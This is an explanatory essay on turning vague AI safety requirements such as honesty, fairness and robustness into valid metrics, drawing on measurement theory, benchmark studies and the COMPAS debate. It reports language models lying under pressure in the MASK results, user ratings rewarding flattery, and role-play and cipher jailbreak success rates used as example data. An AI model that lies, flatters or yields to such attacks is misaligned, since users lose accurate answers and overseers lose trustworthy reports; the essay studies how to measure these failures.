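# Turning a vague AI safety requirement into a valid measurement

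## Requirements, properties and metrics

Laws, technical standards and company policies require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be robust, transparent, fair or honest. Someone must eventually show that a particular system has the required property, usually by reporting a number. Deriving that number from the requirement is a measurement problem. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over such problems since the nineteenth century, and AI researchers have recently begun to borrow their methods.

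A requirement states what a system must be like, for example "the assistant shall be honest". A developer might offer any of three numbers to show that an assistant meets this requirement. The first is accuracy, the share of factual questions the assistant answers correctly. The second is a lie rate, which is how often the assistant, under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The third is how far users say they trust the assistant. All three relate to honesty, but they can rank the same systems differently.

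*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measured accuracy and lying on the same models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was accurate on 79.4% of the items and lied on 48.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate, at 72.1%, but lied on only 28.0%. A buyer would therefore pick Gemini on accuracy but Llama on lie rate. Those models are old, but the ranking of current ones also depends on the metric, even when both metrics come from factual questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, which is possible because a model that knows little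 can still decline to answer.

User ratings rank models differently again. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States chatted with two anonymous language models side by side and chose between them. Of 28 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every dimension, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety", though the trust ratings are a weak signal because people called a tie in 65% of those comparisons. The same model ranked only 13th on HELM, a broad suite of standard tests. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard scores models by the percentage of items on which they do not lie. An experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9, meaning it lied on about 44% of items, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3. The user ratings and MASK scores are only roughly comparable, since the releases differ and the two studies did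 not test the same set of models.

### From requirement to decision

Several steps connect a requirement to a score and then to a decision, and any of them can go wrong. Honesty, for example, is a normative property, meaning that calling a system honest both describes and evaluates it. To measure honesty, someone has to choose a construct, which is the property the score is meant to measure and which can't be observed directly. Operationalization is the set of rules that turn a definition of the construct into observations and numbers. The result is an instrument, which includes everything that produces a score: the test items, the prompting method, the judge, the rubric, the threshold and the aggregation rule. A metric is the quantity the instrument reports, and a score is one value of that metric. Someone then uses the score to make a decision, such as whether to release, buy or certify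 the system.

The danger in moving from a requirement to a construct is a bad definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: undesirable behaviour defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and anyone can apply it without error, but it has nothing to do with safety. Real cases are harder to spot. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". On that definition, a model becomes more honest by learning more facts, even if it is just as willing to deceive as before. Better test items would not fix this, because the fault is in the definition.

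Even when a requirement is well defined, the instrument used to measure it may not fit the definition. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five tests of harmful behaviour, all of which draw their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, and scored the responses to each test's prompts with all five tests' scorers. They collected each model's response to a prompt once and reused it, so that only the scorer changed. On the prompts of a test called ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The 97% figure therefore depends mostly on the scorer, and a report of it is incomplete without the scorer's name.

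Errors can also come from how a test is run. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated fourteen tests that the HELM project had already run. Their ranking of models was close to HELM's on ten tests (mean correlation 0.74) but hardly matched on the other four (0.25). They attributed the mismatch to formatting, because HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question and they had not. Without examples, a model could lose the mark for a correct answer by phrasing it wrongly. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the correlations are very rough, but few developers check even this much. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

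The last step, from score to decision, goes wrong when people infer more from a correct score than it supports. Suppose one method of attacking an AI system succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement about those attempts. The claim that the first method is better, or that a system with a lower figure is safer, is evaluative and needs much more support. They compare it to a drug trial, where a higher three-year survival rate does not show which treatment is better if nobody has checked for side effects. The lie rate can be misread in the same way. Scale Labs gives credit for every response that is not a lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief to contradict, which together make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. A score of 95.3 therefore does not mean that the model tells the truth 95% of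 the time.

Each of the developer's three numbers is a proxy, a metric that people use in place of the goal they care about. A proxy can also stand in for another proxy. An automated judge's score, for example, replaces a human rater's, which is itself a proxy for honesty. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), validity erodes along such chains. Rules that require an evaluation seldom limit them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that where a law requires evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers keep wide discretion over the prompts, scorers and thresholds behind their claims.

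### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale reads three kilograms too high. A woman who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times, and it shows 73 kg each time. The scale has excellent reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. But the readings are wrong, and averaging more of them will not help, because averaging reduces scatter and leaves the offset unchanged. The readings lack validity as a measure of her weight. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct.

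The word "reading" in that definition matters because validity belongs to a use of a number, and one instrument can be valid for one use and invalid for another. The same mis-set scale can still show whether she has lost weight since January, since the three kilograms cancel out. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If the scale's output varied by ten kilograms from one weighing to the next, no single weighing would support a conclusion about her weight or the change in it. But *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score and still systematically miss part of its construct.

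Even a correctly set scale can fail if someone uses its reading as proof that they are physically fit. The reading is exact, and weight is somewhat related to fitness, but the scale doesn't measure fitness. Reporting a model's accuracy as a measure of its honesty seems to fail in the same way, and recalibration can't fix it.

Honesty tests have no equivalent of the known weight used to check a bathroom scale. Desai and colleagues note that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so when a new test disagrees with an older one, either may be at fault. Both may also be sound but measure different things under the same name.

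### Two traditions

The Representational Theory of Measurement, which Patrick Suppes and other philosophers and psychologists developed from the 1950s, deals with such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives its central idea, which is that measuring means mapping relations among objects onto relations among numbers. For example, some rods are longer than others, and two rods laid end to end make a longer one. A good assignment of numbers *f* preserves both facts, so that *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* is longer than *b*, and *f*(*a* joined to *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Some relations among the numbers may not correspond to any relation among the objects. Sixty is twice thirty, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Measuring honesty in this way requires a relation among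 assistants that corresponds to "longer than". Suppose one assistant never misstates a fact but flatters its users about their work, and another does the reverse. There may be no truth about which is more honest, in which case any ranking of the two reflects a choice made by the person ranking them.

The other tradition is validity research, which began in psychology, where people wanted to measure things like intelligence and anxiety, which can't be measured directly the way length can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces construct validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Researchers in this tradition start from a proposed interpretation of a score and look for evidence that would support or undermine it. They check whether the test items cover the property, whether the scores agree with other measures of it, and whether they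 predict behaviour outside the test. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through either prejudice or bad reasoning.

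Neither tradition replaces the other. It might be possible to rank assistants by honesty even if no existing test captures that ranking. And a test with strong evidence behind it might still support only the claim that one assistant is more honest than another. In that case, "twice as honest" would be meaningless.

### Could honesty just be what the test measures?

Operationalists hold that a quantity is whatever its measuring procedure measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by timing an electromagnetic pulse are, strictly speaking, two quantities, length-1 and length-2. Applied to the assistant, the view removes the disagreement about honesty, because accuracy measures honesty-1, the lie rate measures honesty-2 and user trust measures honesty-3.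 Gemini 2.0 Flash is more honest-1 than Llama 3.1 405B but less honest-2, and the two results don't conflict.

This is partly right. Bridgman wanted scientists to check that two procedures agree before assuming they measure the same thing, and he allowed a shared name only as long as the results agreed within experimental error. The developer's three numbers fall far short of that standard. Even an operationalist would object to measuring accuracy and reporting it as "honesty".

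If a regulator or a customer asks whether the lie rate is the right test for honesty, a strict operationalist can only reply that it is the right test for the lie rate. Operationalism also leaves no room for measurement error. If weight is whatever this scale shows, the mis-set scale cannot be wrong, and resetting it changes what "weight" means instead of correcting a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this automatic reliability among the problems that led most later writers to avoid the view. For a normative property such as honesty, the operationalist also cannot explain why the score matters. People require honesty because they value it, and they have reason to value a low score on honesty-2 only if lying less is part of being honest in the ordinary sense, which the operationalist has declined to discuss.

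One can reject operationalism without believing that honesty exists independently of our definitions, as mass does. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the success criterion that a definition sets from the judge that applies it during a test. Where the two disagree, the judge has made an error, even if a committee invented the criterion. We can also ask whether the committee chose well. If a regulator defined "honest" as a lie rate below 5%, that would determine who complies, but not whether the regulator should have chosen that definition.

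### Four questions for a proposed metric

Anyone who proposes a metric for a requirement has to answer four questions. Their order matters, because there is little point in collecting evidence that a score tracks a property before specifying that property.

1. Is the meaning fixed? "Honest" might mean not lying, not misleading by omission, or admitting ignorance, and an assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another.

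2. Does the property have the structure that the numbers assume? A gap of 39 points between two models on a leaderboard means something only if honesty comes in an order and, for many uses, only if equal gaps in the score stand for equal differences in honesty.

3. Does the score track the property? Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 update on the user ratings, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five judgements that each participant gives. A rating for trust may largely record which model the person liked better.

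4. Does it still do so under optimization, once people or training push the score up? In the same data, with the strength of the competing models held fixed, the more flattering answer still wins slightly more often (an odds ratio of 1.12 for each standard deviation of extra flattery). That hardly matters while the ratings only describe finished systems. But a developer who trains an assistant on such ratings rewards flattery over and over, and Prolific calculates that training on the pooled votes would chase a bonus more than double its real size.

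## Fixing what the requirement means

Before anyone can build a test for a requirement, someone has to choose a meaning for its key word. Political scientists have long made such choices about words like "democracy", and AI researchers have borrowed their scheme. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels in turning a word into a number. The background concept is the range of meanings people associate with the word. The systematized concept is the one formulation, usually an explicit definition, that a researcher adopts from that range. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are their results.

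Adcock and Collier assess validity only from the second level down. Scores are valid if they reflect the systematized concept, even if some people dislike that concept. Suppose two scholars agree on every fact about a country that holds free elections but jails journalists, yet disagree about whether it is a democracy. Better data would not help them, because they have to argue about the concept of democracy, which is a separate question from whether the scores are right.

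Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI. They call the third level measurement instruments and the fourth measurements, and they ask more of the second. On their account, a researcher has fully systematized a concept only after listing the variables to observe and stating how the values combine. (They call these variables "indicators", a word that Adcock and Collier use for the scoring procedures as well.)

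### Taking "fair" through the levels

Suppose a company requires its chatbot to "treat social groups fairly". As a background concept, this could mean answering equally well in every dialect, recommending men and women for jobs at equal rates, avoiding stereotypes, or not insulting anyone. The company chooses the last, which is close to Wallach and colleagues' example of text that demeans social groups. It picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. "Demeans" is still too vague, so the company draws on sociolinguistics and social psychology for a list of patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. It counts how often each pattern appears in a response and adds the counts to get the amount of demeaning text.

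Hiring annotators and writing code begin at the third level. The company must decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will read the responses. It must also write guidelines for these annotators, with examples and counterexamples, and set up a procedure for adding up the counts. It then applies the guidelines and procedure to a sample of responses to get the scores, for example nine occurrences per thousand responses.

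The figure of nine could be wrong for two different reasons. A disabled person might point out that the list omits a common pattern, calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Or an auditor might find a bug that drops one of the counts from the sum. Checking the annotators' work would not reveal the omission, because they followed the list correctly. A programmer can fix the bug without asking anyone what "demeaning" means. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the two kinds of fault also lets more people take part, because users and policymakers can criticize a written definition but seldom a scoring script.

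*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation as measuring the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The company has defined the concept but still needs to define the other three. If it samples responses to office workers one month and to teenagers the next, it may get very different numbers for the same chatbot, even with the same definition of the concept.

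### How often researchers skip the definition

Many AI researchers go straight from naming a concept to testing for it, without first defining it precisely. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that define a stereotype only broadly. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Each worker in effect used their own definition, and these definitions may have contradicted one another.

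In *Measuring what Matters*, the review that found so little use of statistical tests, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also examined how common such gaps are. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 by six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

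Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. So roughly 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition, 22% had none, and about 41% had a widely agreed one. Only 53.4% came with evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and the reviewers applied a loose standard, counting authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

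The figures are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figures describe the field as a whole rather than safety tests. Safety tests may well do worse, since Bean and colleagues single out alignment as a category with contested targets such as "harmlessness". A contested definition is still acceptable, because a researcher who states one reading of a disputed word has done what Adcock and Collier ask. The 22% with no definition have a more serious problem, because nobody can tell what would count as an error in their scores.

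### Why normative words resist definition

Some words, such as Adcock and Collier's example "triangle", need little clarification because people routinely understand them in one way. "Fair", "safe" and "honest" are harder to clarify, and not only because they are vague.

Philosophers call words like "courage" and "kindness" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* traces the term to Bernard Williams. Calling a man cruel describes how he treats others and condemns it, while "wrong" condemns without describing much. It is hard to separate out the description and measure it alone, because the evaluation helps determine what the word covers. "Inspirational", for example, is a compliment. People add it to a list of demeaning patterns because they see something condescending in it, and a person who missed this could not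 have worked it out from the entries about animals and diseases.

Normative words are often also essentially contested, a notion that goes back to a 1956 paper by the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Competent speakers understand such a word in different ways, which can conflict. "Tall" is merely vague, so a committee could set the limit at 185 cm and few people would object. If a committee set the meaning of "fair", people who understand the word differently would still object.

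Some definitions are still better than others. Adcock and Collier note that at any given time a word has a fairly stable set of plausible meanings, and a researcher who uses it to mean something else will be misunderstood or ignored. They also warn against claiming that the word itself rules out every other meaning. A researcher should instead defend a definition by the purpose it serves.

When a researcher adopts a definition, every finding that uses the defined term depends on the value judgement in that definition. Alexandrova calls such findings mixed claims, meaning empirical claims about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Examples are "long commutes lower well-being" and "training on user ratings makes assistants less honest". The judgement can determine the result. Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable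 balance of emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life or as good functioning. Alexandrova cites a study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in which higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether money makes people better off therefore depends on which definition the researcher chooses, and survey data cannot settle that choice.

### Two readings of "fair" that cannot both hold

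American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists studied one such tool, COMPAS, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that because the rating was equally accurate for both groups, some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found was unavoidable.

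Her proof uses four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. They are tied together by an identity:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

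Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the tool flags 160 of them, along with 40 of the 800 who do not, a false positive rate of 5%. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the tool has the same precision and miss rate in both.

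Suppose the developer sets both the false positive rate and the miss rate to 20% in both groups. In the second group, the tool then flags 160 reoffenders and 160 others, so its precision there drops to 50%. A judge would have to read the same label as "probably" for one group and "perhaps" for the other. The developer could instead hold precision at 80% and the false positive rate at 5% in both groups, but the tool would then miss 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 20% in the second. As long as the base rates differ, only a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, or one that catches no reoffenders, can have the same precision, false positive rate and miss rate in both groups. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. At those rates, a tool with 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups would have false positive rates of about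 21% and 13%.

Equal precision means that a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in either group. Equal error rates mean that people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk in either group. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness is, not how to measure it. The mathematics hid this disagreement about values from the people the scores affect most.

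Another of Jacobs and Wallach's cases illustrates a dispute about measurement. Some American health systems use models to pick patients for extra care. The models are meant to find those with the greatest health needs, but they use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, and therefore lower costs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Nobody argues that need means cost. The concept was settled but measured badly, so a better instrument would solve the problem, but one could not have reconciled ProPublica with Northpointe.

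Jacobs and Wallach's diagnosis seems right about the two criteria, but both also depend on facts about who reoffended. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Anyone applying either criterion therefore has to settle what "reoffend" means first.

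### Can such a property be measured objectively?

Cases like this suggest an argument that nobody can measure a normative property objectively:

1. To measure a normative property, someone must choose one systematized concept over others.
2. That choice rests on a value judgement, which the facts about the system cannot settle.
3. A result that depends on a value judgement is not objective.
4. Therefore no measurement of a normative property is objective.

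The first premise is true, but the choice of definition does not always matter. If one classifier has smaller gaps between groups than another in precision, false positives and misses, it is fairer on both readings above. Alexandrova recommends checking for this kind of agreement before arguing about definitions, since it gives objectivity without having to settle the argument.

She would also qualify the second premise, because facts can inform values even if they may not entail them. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how institutions harm orphans. Still, it is hard to think of a fact that would settle whether to require equal precision or equal error rates, so the premise holds in the cases that matter here.

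The third premise is the weak one, because "depends on" is ambiguous. A value judgement can determine which question a researcher asks, or it can distort the answer, and only the second is bias. "If fairness requires equal false positive rates, this classifier is unfair" is true when the rates are 20% and 5%, whether or not one accepts that definition of fairness. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a similar point in 1961 when he distinguished endorsing an ideal from estimating how far something exhibits the features of that ideal. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends rewriting mixed claims in this conditional form. The definition is then explicit, and the researcher doesn't impose it on anyone.

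Alexandrova objects that leaving values to philosophers or legislators wastes what scientists have learned about those values. Peters has a good reply, that whoever makes the choice can and should consult the scientists. Alexandrova also objects that the details of the protocol still require value judgements after the definition is fixed, such as which groups to compare, whose annotations to trust and whether a joke counts. Adding these judgements to the "if" keeps the conditional true, but a conditional with too many conditions tells readers little, and in practice people will quote only its conclusion.

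A scientist can report that a system is fair if fairness means, say, equal error rates, but a regulator who has to certify the system as fair cannot leave that condition open. Someone has to assert that the requirement demands equal error rates. The argument therefore fails as a claim about measurement, but it does identify a decision that measurement cannot make. Peters concedes something close to this when he writes that if a small elite studied well-being using only its own obscure theory, the public could object on moral grounds, though the findings might be perfectly objective.

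### Who has the standing to choose

Alexandrova describes two ways experts go wrong here. One is inattention, when they don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She reports, for example, that a British Treasury economist declared, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The other is imposition, when they build in a view that the people under study have good reason to reject.

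Alexandrova proposes consulting those people. Between 2010 and 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing and whether the balance was right. The resulting measure includes happiness and life satisfaction but also life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova would go further and hold deliberative polls, in which scholars of the subject, the researchers doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of those affected discuss the options and try to agree. She admits that this is expensive and might not work. The statistics office could also include almost everything that anyone asked for, which postpones the disagreement until someone has to weigh the items against each other. That would not have helped with COMPAS, where the two sides wanted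 incompatible things.

In AI, whoever builds the test usually chooses what the requirement means. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how a benchmark can become a de facto standard because others adopt it. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, which scores text with an existing automated tool, the Perspective API. Those scores have become an accepted standard for what counts as toxic, despite known biases. They also cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions.

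None of the obvious candidates for deciding what the requirement means has a complete claim to do so. A legislature has the authority to say what its own words require, but may lack the technical knowledge to see that two readings conflict. Developers have that knowledge, but they also have an interest in the outcome. The people the system classifies suffer from its errors, but may disagree among themselves. At the least, a developer should not pick the reading after seeing the scores. The classifier in the example passes on precision and fails on false positives, so a developer free to choose afterwards could always report a pass.

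### What to do when meanings conflict

The simplest approach is to stipulate one meaning for a vague term such as "fair". Everyone then knows what to test, auditors can compare systems, and developers can find out in advance whether a product will comply. However, people will assume the term means more than its definition covers. Certifying a system as having "equal precision across groups" is less likely to cause this misunderstanding than certifying it as "fair".

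A regulator can also ask for a separate measurement for each reading of the requirement. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a phenomenon separately, and this works well for reporting, because a buyer can see both the equal precision and the unequal errors. It works less well for a pass mark. Where base rates differ, a rule that demanded exactly equal precision and exactly equal error rates would fail every useful tool that ever flags anyone wrongly. Tolerances help a little. If the regulator let precision in the second group fall from 80% to 70%, with the same miss rate, the false positive rate there would rise from 5% to about 9%. The gap in false positive rates would narrow from 15 points to 11, but a 10-point gap in precision would open.

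Naming a use in the requirement sometimes eases the conflict. When a high-risk score leads to a longer sentence, a false positive deprives someone of liberty. Chouldechova points out that American probation officers use a different tool, the PCRA, to plan support, so a high score can bring a benefit. The serious error there is a miss, which leaves a person without help, so equal miss rates are the natural requirement. This is a reason to write the use into the definition, and Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues argue that contexts need systematizing just as concepts do. This approach suits a tool with one job, but a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to list, so its developer would have to choose a few and admit that the rest are untested.

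The last option is not to measure. Jacobs and Wallach hold that we should not use a measurement if doing so would compromise values we want to uphold. They also doubt that statistics comparing groups can capture much of what people mean by fairness. They think such statistics might express one or two of the four understandings of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson sets out. If a requirement is about fair procedure, such as whether a person can contest a decision, a score for equal error rates would not show whether it is met. A bad measurement can also do harm. American school districts rated teachers by a statistical model of their pupils' test results, and one experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Districts used such ratings in deciding whom to keep, often without any means of appeal. But a developer who is excused from measuring may do nothing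 at all, so the regulator has to require something else, such as a right to have a person review the decision.

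## Finding out whether the property can be ordered and scaled

A company that has defined "robust" cannot yet assume that robustness comes in amounts. Blood groups, for example, have exact definitions but no order. Before it reports a score, the company has to find out whether any two of its systems can be ranked by robustness, and whether the gaps between scores correspond to differences in robustness. The Representational Theory of Measurement provides tests for both. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published the first volume of its standard text, *Foundations of Measurement*, in 1971.

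### From relations to numbers

The theory starts from an empirical relational structure, which is a set of objects together with the relations that hold among them. Here the objects could be five language models and the relation "at least as robust as", written ≿. A numerical relational structure has the same form, but its objects are numbers and its relation is ≥. A measurement scale is a homomorphism from the first structure to the second, meaning a mapping *f* that carries the relation over:

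*a* ≿ *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*)

Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls this two-way version a strong homomorphism. An ordinary homomorphism guarantees only the step from the facts to the numbers, so a reader needs the strong version to infer the facts from a score.

Measurement theorists then prove two theorems, which *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) describes. A representation theorem shows that such a mapping exists if the relation satisfies certain conditions, called axioms. A uniqueness theorem shows which other assignments of numbers would work equally well.

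For a finite set of models, a ranking needs two axioms:

- Completeness: for any two models *a* and *b*, either *a* ≿ *b* or *b* ≿ *a*, or both.
- Transitivity: if *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *c*, then *a* ≿ *c*.

These are enough because we can score each model by the number of models in the set that it is at least as robust as, including itself. If *a* ≿ *b*, then by transitivity *a* is at least as robust as every model that *b* is at least as robust as, so *a*'s count is no lower than *b*'s. If *a* is strictly more robust than *b*, *a*'s count is higher, because it includes *a* and *b*'s does not. The counts therefore reproduce the order, but so does any strictly increasing function of them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 4 and 9, or 1, 2 and 700, so an order alone doesn't determine the size of the gaps between scores.

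### Two models that resist different attacks

Real models can easily violate the completeness axiom. Take three models and two ways of getting them to misbehave: asking them to play a character who would comply, and writing the request in a cipher. The table gives the share of attempts that succeed.

| Model | Role-play | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 35% | 45% |

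X is "at least as robust as" Y if neither attack succeeds more often against X than against Y. By this definition, A and B are both more robust than C, but neither A nor B is at least as robust as the other. The relation is transitive but not complete, so it is a partial order. No single score can represent it exactly, because any two scores are either equal or ordered, and A and B are neither. For example, the average success rate is 25% for A, 25% for B and 40% for C. This correctly puts C last, but it makes A and B look equally robust, even though their success rates differ by 20 points on each attack.

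Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same problem for the relation "at least as capable as" and accepts that a single scale of capability might not exist. A developer can restore completeness, so that any two systems can be ranked, by claiming robustness to role-play only or by weighting the attacks to produce a composite score, which needs its own justification.

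Comparing models by counting which one wins on more attacks can break transitivity, though it seems to avoid the need for weights. For example, suppose the order from most to least resistant is D, E, F for one attack, E, F, D for a second, and F, D, E for a third. D beats E on two of the three attacks, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two. A score *f* would have to satisfy *f*(D) > *f*(E) > *f*(F) > *f*(D), which is impossible.

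Ties can also make an ordering inconsistent. Suppose testers treat two models as equally robust whenever their failure rates are within four points, because the test cannot separate them. Models at 10% and 13% then tie, and so do models at 13% and 16%, but models at 10% and 16% do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that approximate equality is not transitive even for physical magnitudes. Reporting each rate with its margin of error is safer than declaring ties.

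### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how you can change their numbers without losing information. He began with four types and later used the term "absolute" for scales with a natural unit, such as counts. Most of the AI examples below are Perrier's.

| Scale type | Changes that lose no information | Everyday example | AI example |
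|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Blood group | Model architecture |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Leaderboard rank |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Capability score with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length | Energy used in training |
| Absolute | None | Number of people in a room | Share of test runs that failed |

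A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth does not change when one permissible scale replaces another. People often make meaningless statements because such statements can still be true of the numbers on the scale they are using.

Suppose a safety team rates incidents from 1 (trivial) to 5 (catastrophic). One system had two incidents, rated 1 and 5, and another had two, rated 3 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second system looks worse. The team then decides that 5 is too low for a catastrophe and changes the top rating to 9. The incidents stay in the same order, but the averages are now 5 and 3.5, so the first system looks worse. If the ratings convey only order, the incidents alone don't determine which system has the higher average severity. Rizza remarks that anyone can manipulate such an average at will by stretching or shrinking the differences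 between ranks.

The team can still say that the first system had the worst incident and that each system had one incident rated 4 or above. It can also compare some averages. Incidents rated 2 and 5 have a higher average than incidents rated 1 and 4 however the ratings are renumbered, as long as their order stays the same, because 2 ranks above 1 and 5 ranks above 4. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and Perrier suggests using it to compare systems whose results vary from run to run.

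People often know the order of the levels and something about the gaps between them, but not the exact size of each gap. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that some scales lie between ordinal and interval. The safety team might be sure, for example, that each step up in severity is at least as large as the one below it. Incidents rated 1 and 5 are then at least as severe on average as two incidents rated 3, because the gap from 3 to 5 is at least as large as the gap from 1 to 3. But this knowledge does not settle the original comparison, because both the old labels and the new ones are consistent with it.

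The table below shows what some common claims require.

| Claim | Weakest scale type that supports it |
|---|---|
| "P has a higher safety rating than Q" | Ordinal |
| "Most of P's incidents were rated 4 or above" | Ordinal |
| "Average severity fell from 3.5 to 3" | Interval |
| "Safety improved more this year than last year" | Interval |
| "P is twice as safe as Q" | Ratio |
| "The new version is 20% safer" | Ratio |

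A rating that gives only an order can't support claims about averages, the size of improvements or multiples. The exception is a comparison of averages where one set of ratings stochastically dominates the other. The arithmetic can be done in every case, even when the result is meaningless. Rizza points out that multiplying two debts, written as negative numbers, gives a positive number, but this doesn't mean that two debts make a credit.

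People disagree about how strictly the rule should govern statistical tests. *Measured Inference* illustrates the issue with a chief executive who is worried about sexual harassment and asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Comparing average ratings treats the steps between ratings as equal. The Mann-Whitney U test uses only the ranks of the answers, so replacing the ratings with other numbers in the same order cannot change its result.

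### Failure rates as measures of safety

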